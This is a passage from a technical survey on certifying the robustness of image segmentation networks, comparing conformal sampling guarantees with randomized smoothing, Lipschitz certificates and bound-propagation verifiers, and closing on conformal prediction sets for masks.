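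At the CamVid pixel in row 111 and column 523, sky leads tree by 0.169. Suppose the worst perturbation in the ball lowers this lead by 1.69, ten times the amount needed to change the label. Random perturbations would then typically move the lead by 0.0012, and only one in a thousand would lower it by more than 0.0036. Because the lead would be almost constant across the samples, a conformal analysis could certify the pixel, even though an attacker could change its label with a perturbation one tenth the length of the ball's radius.

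These ratios hold for any weights because a Euclidean ball is the same in every direction. In a box, the ratios depend on how many coefficients matter. If all 124,416 darkening coefficients of the CamVid picture affect the lead equally and the analyst samples each one uniformly, the lead typically deviates from the middle of its range by 1/611 of the largest possible deviation. If only 100 of them matter, the fraction is 1/17.

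### Random noise and attacks on trained networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same square root applies to linear classifiers with any number of classes. A perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the label. They also found that the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$ for an attacker who can search only within $m$ randomly chosen dimensions. An attacker confined to a random 1 percent of the dimensions of a CamVid image would therefore need a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one. Both results extend to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are flat enough, and the boundaries must be flatter as $m$ shrinks. On four trained classifiers, with $m$ between $d$ and $d/100$, the average measured length was within 10 percent of the prediction.

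Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bounded the probability of finding an adversarial region by chance. If a flat boundary lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from an image, a uniform draw from a ball of radius $\rho$ crosses it with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

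For the CamVid pixel above, where $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\rho$, this is less than $10^{-4{,}525}$.

The paper also tested trained classifiers. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a gradient attack succeeded on 90 percent of test images in the median case. The researchers then drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of those images. Perturbations up to twice as long as the successful attack changed the label of 0.17 percent of the images, and perturbations up to ten times as long changed 41 percent. For the network ResNet50 on the larger photographs of ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2 percent of images, but random perturbations up to ten times as long changed the label of only 2.5 percent of those.

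The linear model underestimates how often random draws succeed on CIFAR-10. With 3,072 input numbers and a flat boundary, the bound implies that 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's length would succeed on at most 0.02 percent of images, but the measured figure was 41 percent. Evidently, either real boundaries curve over such distances or the attack missed some shorter perturbations. The factor of 1,440 is therefore a rough guide to the size of the gap, not a prediction for BiSeNet.

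A network can do very well against random noise and fail completely against an attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared ways of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and the share of correctly classified images that keep their label under at least 99 percent of uniform random perturbations of size up to 0.03:

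| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Images stable under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% |

Training with random noise improved stability under random noise but not under attack. Training with adversarial examples improved stability under both but lowered clean accuracy. The last two networks differ by only three percentage points in the right-hand column, so a high score there gives little indication of how a network will perform under attack.

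Segmentation networks are harder to attack than classifiers, because ruining the mask means changing thousands of labels with one perturbation. The usual attack repeatedly takes a step that increases the network's average error over all pixels, then moves the image back into the permitted set. With the standard error measure, pixels that are already wrong dominate the steps, so much of each step is wasted. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) therefore begins by giving more weight to pixels that the network labels correctly and with high confidence, and shifts the weight during the attack. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with low-confidence pixels and spreads the perturbation to more confident ones.

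Matyasko and colleagues ran six attacks for 300 steps each on PSPNet, a segmentation network that labels 95.3 percent of Cityscapes pixels correctly. When each colour channel could change by at most a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy fell to between 6.5 and 22.1 percent, depending on the attack. With a full step, it fell to between 0.0 and 3.9 percent. Every pixel that went from right to wrong changed its label, so the strongest attacks changed about 95 percent of the labels at once, and at most about 5 percent of the pixels could meet the strict definition of robust. A version of PSPNet trained with adversarial examples kept 62.9 percent accuracy at a quarter of a step, but no more than 16.2 percent at a full step.

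Matyasko and colleagues did not test random noise for comparison, but Hashemi and colleagues sampled random perturbations of Cityscapes images, using a different network, HRNetV2, and drawing uniformly from Euclidean balls. When the radius grew from 0.17 to 0.82, the share of pixels that the plain box could not certify rose only from 0.064 to 0.076 percent. The linear model would predict this small rise, since random perturbations of that length hardly move the logits. The result doesn't prove that those balls contain adversarial examples. On a full-size Cityscapes image, changing every channel by a quarter of a step gives a perturbation of length 2.5, three times the largest radius in the test. An attack on the same network within the same balls would settle whether they contain adversarial examples, with little effort.

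### Other distributions on the same set

NNV3's documentation lists the need for a sampling distribution first among the method's limitations. Uniform draws from a ball around a CamVid image look like fine grain, with neighbouring pixels unrelated. An analyst could instead draw noise on a grid of 90 by 120 points and enlarge it eightfold, which gives soft blotches of the same total length. These perturbations vary in only 32,400 dimensions. If the weights $w$ in the linear model are equally smooth, the blotches typically change the lead by $1/\sqrt{32{,}400} = 1/180$ of the worst case, eight times as much as the grain does. An analyst could therefore certify a pixel under the grain but not under the blotches.

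In the PRBench experiments, the standard ResNet-18 kept its correct label under 61.7 percent of uniform perturbations of size 0.1, compared with 44.2 percent of Gaussian ones and 43.2 percent of Laplace ones. Some of this difference may arise because noise distributions with the same nominal size can differ in average strength.

The method also allows calibration samples that come from an attack instead of random noise. An analyst could start an attack from a random point, run it for 300 steps and use the result as one sample. Independent repetitions satisfy the statistical assumptions, so the guarantee would cover that attack on that image. Generating 8,000 samples this way would take 2.4 million gradient computations, and the guarantee would not extend to a different attack. Running one strong attack before calibration takes much less computation, and a success proves that some perturbation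 in the set can change a label. The toolbox's probabilistic mode searches for such a perturbation with random samples, which is a weak test in high dimensions for the reasons given above.

### Why more samples do not close the gap

More draws reduce the share of the perturbation set that calibration can miss, so an analyst might try to approach the worst case simply by drawing more. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* calculates how many samples this takes for systems that evolve over time. The task is to reconstruct the set of all possible end states to within a Hausdorff distance $h$, using only the end states reached from $N$ random starting states.

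The calculation rests on three assumptions. The starting states fill a region with the same volume as a ball of radius $\rho$ and without sharp corners or thin spikes. The sampling density nowhere falls below a fixed fraction of the uniform density. The dynamics are Lipschitz, which means here that two trajectories can move apart by at most some factor $K$ over the period considered. For uniform sampling, the part of the end set within distance $h$ of any of its points then has a probability of at least

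$$\left(\frac{h}{2K\rho}\right)^{d}.$$

A set that leaves out less probability than this cannot miss such a part entirely, so high enough coverage implies closeness. But the coverage required rises quickly with dimension. If $h$ is a tenth of $K\rho$, the expression is 0.0025 in two dimensions and 0.000125 in three. Coverage of 99.9 percent, which leaves out up to 0.001 of the probability, is enough in two dimensions but may not be in three.

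The paper then proves that, with uniform sampling and confidence $1-\delta$, every possible end state lies within $h$ of some sample if

$$N \;\ge\; \left(\frac{4K\rho}{h}\right)^{d}\left[d \ln\frac{8K\rho}{h} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

When $h$ is a tenth of $K\rho$ and the confidence is 0.999, this comes to 452 samples in one dimension, 25,000 in two, 1.3 million in three and 63 million in four.

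A lower bound shows that no cleverer use of the samples avoids the exponential growth. For small enough $h$, if

$$N \;<\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{K\rho}{2h}\right)^{d}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta},$$

every estimator based on independent samples fails on some system in the class with a probability above $\delta$. The proof constructs two starting regions, each a ball with a small hole, and puts the hole in a different place in each. Few samples land where either hole might be, so the data usually fit both regions. The two bounds depend on $h$ in the same way, apart from a logarithm, but their constants differ by a factor of $2 \cdot 8^d$.

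Simulations of a robot arm showed the same trend. According to the fitted error curves, halving the Hausdorff error takes about 12 times as many random samples with four state variables and about 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the starting states adversarially reduced the factor for eight variables to about 23. The lower bound doesn't cover adversarial sampling, because each choice depends on earlier results.

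The upper bound carries over to neural networks. Its proof uses the dynamics only through the factor $K$, which can be replaced by the Lipschitz constant of a network, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. The exponent $d$ becomes the number of independent perturbation coefficients and doesn't depend on the number of logits. A box of coefficients violates the assumption about corners, but the proof's volume estimate still holds because at least a fraction $2^{-d}$ of any small ball around a corner lies inside the box. At the accuracy above, a few hundred samples are enough for a brightness change with a single coefficient, but for independent changes to every channel of every pixel in a CamVid image, the formula gives a number with 3.3 million digits.

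The lower bound assumes an estimator that doesn't know the starting region, so it doesn't apply directly to verifying a network, where the analyst knows the perturbation set exactly and lacks only knowledge of how the network behaves on it. A simple argument leads to a similar conclusion there. A function with Lipschitz constant $K$ can be constant on the ball except for one peak, slightly higher than $2h$, that occupies only about $(2h/K\rho)^d$ of the volume. Samples that miss the peak are identical to samples from a constant function, so a method that relies on samples alone needs on the order of $(K\rho/2h)^d$ of them. For a CamVid image and the same accuracy, that number has 1.4 million digits.

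The weak points of real networks need not be this hard to find. Gradient attacks find them in a few hundred steps by following the slope of the network's output. The exponential number of samples is needed when the network is treated as a black box, and both attackers and worst-case methods can avoid this by using the weights.

### Robust conformal inference as a remedy

Hashemi and colleagues write that their assumption of a sampling distribution "can be readily extended to worst-case distribution analysis". They leave this extension to future work, but propose using robust conformal inference, which maintains coverage for every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration distribution. This would help an analyst whose noise model is slightly wrong, but it would not guarantee robustness against attackers, because the usual divergence bounds exclude the distributions attackers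 would produce.

An attacker who always submits the same adversarial image corresponds to a distribution with all its probability on one point. A continuous sampling distribution gives that point zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampling distribution to the attacker's is therefore infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains the attacker's distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. A ball of that radius contains every distribution, so calibration can no longer give a useful bound.

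Digital images take finitely many values, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is finite, but it is still large. If each pixel channel in a CamVid image can take three values with equal probability, the divergence is $2{,}073{,}600 \times \ln 3$, or about 2.3 million.

Considering an attacker who varies the image doesn't help much either. If this attacker draws from the sampling distribution restricted to a region of probability $p$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is now $\ln(1/p)$. A ball of that radius also contains the restriction to every other region of probability $p$, so the reachable set can't leave out any of them, and establishing this by calibration takes on the order of $1/p$ samples. In the linear model, the region where the lead falls by at least 1 percent of the worst case requires about $4 \times 10^{46}$ samples.

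A ball defined by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, can contain a single adversarial image. To calibrate for such a ball, the analyst has to bound how much the score can change when any image in the set moves a short distance, which is again the worst-case problem.

### When the random claim is the relevant one

Many perturbations, such as thermal noise in a camera, are not chosen by an attacker to hit the one direction in two million that erases a pedestrian. A worst-case analysis can reject a network because of patterns that the camera would never produce. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep the risk of a wrong output below an acceptable level. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the probability of robustness as the long-run share of independent perturbations that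 leave the output unchanged. Engineers can compare this frequency with the failure rates of other components. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues for training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all. This takes the same amount of data as ordinary training, whereas training against the worst case can require arbitrarily more.

For sensor noise, measurement can justify the choice of distribution. An engineer can photograph a still scene several thousand times, subtract the average image and use the differences as perturbations. A uniform distribution on a ball is a poor substitute, because camera noise usually grows with brightness and is often correlated between neighbouring pixels. A guarantee based on the measured noise applies as long as the camera keeps behaving as it did during the recording, so a change in temperature or exposure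 time requires new measurements.

Even if the perturbations are sampled from the right distribution, a 99.9 percent guarantee may be too weak. A fixed camera that records 30 images per second of an unchanging scene could produce an output outside the reachable set every 33 seconds on average without violating the guarantee. Reducing the rate to once an hour, with a confidence of 0.999, takes at least 746,000 calibration samples. That is a lot of computation for one image, but it is feasible, unlike the number of samples needed to approach the worst case.

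## Certificates that hold for every perturbation

A guarantee against attackers, called a worst-case certificate, has to cover every image in the perturbation set, including the rare ones that random sampling misses. There are three main ways to get one for segmentation. The first takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, which changes the model in use. The second requires special training to produce a network whose logits change only slowly as the image changes. The third bounds the outputs of an existing network layer by layer, but has so far worked only on small segmentation networks.

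### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published randomized smoothing for large image classifiers in 2019. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapted it to segmentation as SegCertify. The analyst adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every channel of the image, runs the network and records each pixel's label, then repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed model gives each pixel the label it received most often.

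Suppose a pixel gets the label sky with probability $p$. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, all the noisy copies shift with it, and $p$ changes. The damage is greatest when the images that the network labels sky fill one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that case the boundary lies at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the shift, the probability of sky is therefore at least

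$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. No attack of that length can take away sky's majority. The argument uses nothing about the network's layers, and the number of pixels does not appear in it.

For a whole mask, Fischer and colleagues first considered two direct extensions. Treating each complete mask as one class fails because a single flickering pixel produces a different class. Giving every pixel its own radius and taking the smallest fails for the same reason. SegCertify instead fixes a threshold $\tau$ between one half and 1, certifies the pixels whose top label has a probability above $\tau$, and abstains on the rest. All certified pixels then share the radius

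$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.17. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.95$, it is 0.82.

The analyst can only estimate the probabilities, so they use a few noisy runs to choose a candidate label for each pixel and a fresh set of runs to test it. A full Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels and needs one test for each. To keep the probability of even one false certificate below 0.001, the Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, allows each test an error probability of $4.8 \times 10^{-10}$. With 100 runs and $\tau = 0.75$, a pixel then needs the same label in at least 98 runs, compared with 89 if it were the only pixel. Fischer and colleagues mostly use Holm's correction, which relaxes the requirement as tests succeed. Once about 78 percent of the pixels have passed with the same label in at least 98 runs, the others need only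 97.

The Bonferroni correction is the same union bound that made pixel-by-pixel conformal calibration require billions of samples. Far fewer samples are enough here because the test for each pixel only has to establish that one label wins more than 75 or 95 percent of the votes, not that the pixel fails less than once in a billion runs. If a label's true share of the votes is at most $\tau$, the probability that it wins all $n$ runs is at most $\tau^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. At $\tau = 0.95$, 419 runs are enough for a unanimous pixel to pass, and Fischer and colleagues used 500.

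They tested HRNetV2 on 100 Cityscapes images, shrunk to a quarter of their height and width before segmentation. An ordinary network labelled 93 percent of pixels correctly, and one trained with noise labelled 87 percent. The smoothed version of the second network had a certified accuracy of 84 percent at radius 0.17, with 7 percent abstentions, and 77 percent at radius 0.82, with 20 percent abstentions. Certifying an image took 70 seconds at the smaller radius and 230 at the larger. Shrinking the image helps because it averages out some of the noise. At full size, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 0.34, certified accuracy was only 34 percent.

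### What the vote protects

A smoothing certificate covers only the voting model. An attack may still change the original network's label at a pixel where the vote stays the same, so the operator must use the vote for every image processed in deployment. Each vote requires running the network 100 or more times, which is too slow for most real-time applications.

Fischer and colleagues also state their theorem slightly too strongly. They claim that the abstaining model gives the same answer at every image within radius $R$, but their proof only shows that the top label keeps more than half of the votes. If a pixel's top label has probability $p = 0.76$ and the threshold is 0.75, an attack of length $R$ can lower that probability to 0.51. The model would then abstain, but the attack can't make it output a different label. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations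 via Randomized Smoothing*, repeat the theorem in the same form and use it to certify which pixels of an image matter most to a classifier.

The same four researchers had introduced AdaptiveCertify in 2024 to reduce abstentions. When a pixel's exact label is unstable, the method can certify a coarser one, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". LocalizedLP, by Schuchardt and colleagues, instead relies on a pixel's label depending mostly on nearby parts of the image. It uses 153,600 noisy runs and takes about 20 minutes per Cityscapes image.

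Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) introduce the newest variant, which changes the noise, in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. They argue that ordinary noise mostly produces images that nobody would encounter. Their method finds the 500 training images nearest to the input and adds noise only along the directions in which these images differ, in proportion to the variation in each direction. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that extends further in directions where similar images vary more.

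On CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of faces with annotated parts, Niazi and colleagues smoothed a BiSeNet without retraining it:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy, ordinary noise | Certified accuracy, noise along image variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| 0.10 | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.50 | 26.9% | 84.3% |
| 1.00 | 27.0% | 67.8% |

The two right-hand columns cover different regions, so the gap between them does not measure an improvement in the same guarantee. At $\sigma = 0.5$, ordinary smoothing covers every perturbation up to length 0.34. The ellipsoid covers combined changes of up to 0.34 standard deviations of the local variation, within at most 499 dimensions. An attack on individual pixels almost always falls outside those dimensions, so the ellipsoid doesn't cover it. The network was also not trained on noisy images, which probably hurt its performance more under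 ordinary noise.

The certificate also assumes that the model keeps using noise directions from the neighbours of the clean image $x$ when the input changes to an altered image $z$. A deployed system receives only $z$. If it uses the neighbours of $z$ instead, it smooths with different noise, and the certificate no longer applies. Niazi and colleagues state that they hold the noise fixed, and they cite earlier work showing that input-dependent noise can invalidate certificates unless it varies slowly.

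### Networks whose logits change slowly

A Lipschitz certificate avoids sampling altogether. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving the image by a distance $\epsilon$ moves the whole vector of logits by at most $L\epsilon$. To change a pixel's label, an attacker must close the lead $M$ of the top logit over the second. The cheapest way is to lower one by $M/2$ and raise the other by $M/2$, which moves the logits by $M/\sqrt{2}$. The pixel therefore keeps its label against every perturbation shorter than

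$$R_{ij} = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extends this to many pixels. Different pixels have different logits, so to change several labels an attacker must change each pixel's logits separately, and the squares of the required changes add up. The analyst sorts the pixels by $R_{ij}$ and adds up the values of $R_{ij}^2$, smallest first, stopping before the sum exceeds $\epsilon^2$. The number of pixels included in the sum is the largest number whose labels could change.

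If a network with $L = 1$ had produced the logits for the earlier CamVid pixel, where sky leads tree by 0.169, the pixel's radius would be 0.119. Even if every pixel in the picture had the same lead, an attack of length 0.17 could change at most two labels, because the squared radii of three pixels add up to 0.043 and the attack's squared length is only 0.029. A large loss of certified accuracy at radius 0.17 must therefore come from pixels with tiny leads or labels that were already wrong.

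Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is intractable, and multiplying the constants of its layers usually gives a bound too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues constrain the layers during training so that this product remains a usable bound. They built a version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, in this way. They excluded attention-based architectures because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

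On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, they compared it with SegCertify applied to an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained with noise. They counted abstentions as errors:

| Radius | Method | Network runs per image | Time per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 60 s | 53.5% |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 62 s | 83.1% |
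| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63 s | 84.8% |

SegCertify's jump from 38.9 to 84.8 percent is largely due to the multiple-testing correction. When the image has a million pixels, even a unanimous vote over 60 runs can only establish that the probability is at least about 0.71. Reaching radius 0.17 then takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.31, which harms the network's accuracy. With 120 runs, a standard deviation of 0.17 is enough. Doubling the runs adds only about three seconds, so the lower figure is a poor measure of what smoothing can achieve.

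Because these results come from two different networks, Massena and colleagues also ran both methods on one Lipschitz network, using Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy runs to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did. But the bound is also loose, because it assumes an attacker can produce any change in the logits of length $L\epsilon$, including changes no input causes. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under actual attacks widened at larger radii.

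On Kvasir-SEG, a collection of endoscopy images, the guarantee was much weaker. At radius 0.1, the certified limit on missed polyp pixels was 61 percent, counting those the network already missed on clean images. At 0.3, the limit was 87 percent.

These certificates use the annotation only to define what counts as an error. Massena and colleagues also define a stability certificate that compares each label with the network's prediction on the clean image. Like the robustness value of Hashemi and colleagues, it gives a lower bound on the share of labels that stay the same, but this bound holds for every perturbation in the ball and requires no calibration samples.

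The balls are small, however. Massena and colleagues use channel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, a perturbation of length 0.17 can change one channel of one pixel by 43 grey levels out of 255, but brightening the whole image by one grey level takes a perturbation of length 7. The smoothing certificates of Fischer and colleagues have a larger radius, up to 0.82, but brightening a full-size Cityscapes image by one grey level takes a perturbation of length 9.8 on the same scale.

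### Bounding an existing network layer by layer

The most direct certificate would apply to the original network, without voting or retraining. Star sets, described earlier, can provide one. Bound propagation can too. It encloses each layer's outputs between linear functions and passes these bounds forward or backward through the network. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether the network is robust, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the analysis on each.

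Hashemi and colleagues tried NNV, which uses star sets, and α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation, on UNet1, UNet2 and BiSeNet, three networks from the conformal experiments. Both tools ran out of memory on the machine that completed the conformal analysis. Hashemi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks and the large perturbations, so the tools might still work with much smaller perturbations or more memory.

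VNN-COMP 2026, the annual contest for verification tools, gives some idea of what deterministic methods can handle. α,β-CROWN won both tracks. Ladner and colleagues list 30 scored benchmarks with 3,618 problems and describe none of the benchmarks as a segmentation task. The 2022 contest included small segmentation networks, which had fewer than a million parameters according to Massena and colleagues.

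Parameter count alone doesn't explain the absence. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, eleven times as many as BiSeNet. But VGG-16 gives a whole image one label, and some of the benchmark's 18 problems alter only one pixel. The contest's simplified YOLO object detector outputs 21,125 numbers, compared with BiSeNet's 8.3 million. Its specifications also require only that at least one box still detects the object, while a robustness value requires a verdict for every pixel.

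The contest has no separate category for probabilistic verdicts. NNV and its Python successor n2v both include a conformal mode, and an "unsat" verdict from that mode would score the same as a proof. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, so answering raises a tool's expected score whenever its verdict has more than a 93.75 percent chance of being judged correct. Under the 2026 rules, a rival's counterexample that meets the output conditions only within a numerical tolerance doesn't count against an "unsat" verdict.

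Another entrant, SobolBox, can report "unsat" after sampling and optimization find no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The contest also includes a direct test of this weakness in SoundnessBench, where some problems have planted counterexamples that standard gradient attacks rarely find.

NNV finished fifth in the regular track and n2v finished eighth, and neither is on the list of tools with incorrect results. That list includes several deterministic tools, such as NeuralSAT with 94 entries, although it also counts answers that lacked a required counterexample. A worst-case certificate therefore depends on both the software and the mathematics being correct.

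### The Cityscapes comparison

Hashemi and colleagues put conformal inference and randomized smoothing side by side on Cityscapes with HRNetV2. They copied the smoothing figures from the 2024 AdaptiveCertify paper and computed the plain conformal box themselves, for balls of the same radius and with 99 percent coverage. The last three columns give the percentage of pixels without a certificate:

| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Conformal box | AdaptiveCertify | SegCertify |
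|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1686 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0642% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.2226 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.0676% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.3372 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.0705% | 15% | 26% |
| 0.4112 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.0727% | 9% | 12% |
| 0.5428 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.0732% | 18% | 22% |
| 0.8224 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.0758% | 28% | 39% |

The table's SegCertify column cites a 2021 paper by Fiacchini and Alamo about linear systems with disturbances, but the method comes from Fischer and colleagues. They shrank the images before segmentation and reported 20 percent abstentions at the last row's noise level and threshold, about half the figure in the table. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the set-up, even within one method.

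At radius 0.8224, the conformal box appears to leave about 500 times fewer pixels uncertified than SegCertify. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ, but they still treat the box's unknown pixels as equivalent to SegCertify's abstentions. SegCertify's guarantee covers every perturbation in the ball, but it applies to a smoothed model that classifies pixels by majority vote. The conformal guarantee applies to the original network and covers at least 99 percent of uniformly drawn perturbations.

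The two tests use random perturbations of very different sizes. A Cityscapes image has 6,291,456 channel values, so a random perturbation of length 0.8224 typically changes each one by 0.00033, which is 0.8224 divided by the square root of the number of values. If channel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a tenth of a grey level. Hashemi and colleagues do not state the scale for Cityscapes, but their CamVid radii, 50/255 and 150/255, suggest this one. On a scale from 0 to 255, the change would be even smaller. SegCertify adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every channel, which is half of the full brightness range and about 1,500 times as much. It abstains on pixels whose labels do not stay the same reliably enough under that noise.

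The table supports this explanation. Between the third and fourth rows, the radius grows from 0.34 to 0.41, yet SegCertify's abstentions fall from 26 to 12 percent. The noise was also halved, which outweighed the stricter threshold. The box column, which depends only on the radius, rises slightly.

The smoothing theorem can convert a guarantee for random perturbations into one for every perturbation. In so many dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.00033 has almost the same length as a uniform draw from the ball. If the analyst had calibrated the box with this noise and obtained the same result, all the certified pixels would keep their labels together in at least 99 percent of draws. Each pixel would then keep its own label at least that often, so the theorem would apply to all of them without any further correction for multiple tests. A model that votes over this noise would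 keep those labels against every perturbation up to $0.00033 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99)$, or about 0.0008, which is roughly a thousandth of the radius in the table.

The conformal box could also use SegCertify's noise as its sampling distribution. Every pixel the box correctly certified would then keep its label in at least 99 percent of draws, which is more than the 95 percent that SegCertify requires. With enough samples, SegCertify would certify all of those pixels and possibly others. The box could therefore not leave fewer pixels uncertified than SegCertify, and the ranking in the table would become a tie or reverse.

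## Prediction sets that cover the true mask

A network can give a pixel the same wrong label under every perturbation. To build a set that contains the true labels of a new image, the analyst needs calibration images labelled pixel by pixel. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (Munim, Saiem and Adnan, 2026) puts the labelling time at more than 1.5 hours for one Cityscapes image. Labelling the 999 images required for 99.9 percent coverage would take about 1,500 hours, so most such studies aim for error rates between 1 and 10 percent.

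### Why the image is the unit

The roughly 20 million pixels in ten Cityscapes images do not count as 20 million calibration samples, because they are not exchangeable with the pixels of a new image. Pixels in one image share the same weather, light and camera, and when the network misreads one object, thousands of neighbouring labels are wrong together. A pixel from the new image therefore has more in common with the rest of that image than with the calibration pixels, so swapping it with one of them would change the joint distribution.

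As an extreme case, suppose that ten calibration images have a million pixels each and that all the pixels in an image have the same nonconformity score. An analyst who counts pixels and wants 99.9 percent coverage takes the score of rank 9,990,001, which is the score of the worst image. A new image is worse than all ten with probability 1/11, and then all its pixels fall outside their prediction sets, so the real coverage is 90.9 percent. An analyst who counted images instead would see that ten are too few for 99.9 percent coverage.

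The analyst computes one score or loss per image, but doesn't need every pixel to do so. Munim and colleagues use 4,096 random pixels from each image. The share of missed labels in the sample equals, on average, the share in the whole image, so a bound on the expected share in the sample also holds for the full mask. This works only for a loss that averages over pixels. If the goal were instead to cover the true label of every pixel, the guarantee would apply only to the sampled pixels.

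### Masks with several labels per pixel

Most prediction sets for segmentation start from the softmax, which exponentiates each logit at a pixel and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive scores that add up to 1. If sky, tree, building and pedestrian were the only classes, their softmax scores at the CamVid pixel in row 111 and column 523 would be 0.39, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.06. Networks are often overconfident, so these scores are not reliable probabilities, but they do rank the classes.

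Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, give each pixel all the labels whose softmax score $p$ reaches a cut-off $1-\theta$:

$$C_\theta(i,j) = \{\, l : p(i,j,l) \ge 1-\theta \,\}.$$

At the CamVid pixel, a cut-off of 0.35 gives {sky}, 0.30 gives {sky, tree} and 0.20 gives {sky, tree, building}. Lowering the cut-off never removes a label, so the masks are nested. Mossina and colleagues always include the top label, so no pixel has an empty label set. A single number $\theta$ controls the size of the whole multi-label mask and has to be chosen by calibration.

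The choice depends on what counts as an error. Mossina and colleagues consider three losses:

| Target | Loss of one image | Guarantee for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 1 if any true label is missing, otherwise 0 | all true labels covered with probability $1-\epsilon$ |
| A share $q$ of pixels | 1 if fewer than $q$ of the true labels are covered, otherwise 0 | at least $q$ covered with probability $1-\epsilon$ |
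| Expected error | share of true labels that are missing | at most $\epsilon$ missing on average |

The share target implies a bound on the expected error. If at least 95 percent of the pixels are covered in 99 percent of images, the average share of missing labels is at most $0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01$, or just under 6 percent. A bound on the expected error implies only a weak bound on the share. If the expected error is 1 percent, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most one image in ten misses a tenth or more of its labels.

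### Conformal risk control

The first two losses take only the values 0 and 1, so ordinary conformal calibration can handle them. The third needs the extension that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced for any loss that has an upper bound $B$ and never rises as the prediction set grows. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss of image $i$ at set size $\theta$. With $m$ calibration images and a target $\epsilon$, the analyst picks the smallest $\theta$ for which

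$$\frac{L_1(\theta) + \dots + L_m(\theta) + B}{m+1} \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

If no value passes, the analyst takes the largest set, which must itself have a loss of at most $\epsilon$. A set containing every label has a loss of zero. The chosen value $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{m+1}(\hat\theta)\right] \le \epsilon .$$

The $B$ in the numerator is the correction term. It stands for the unknown loss of the new image and assumes the worst.

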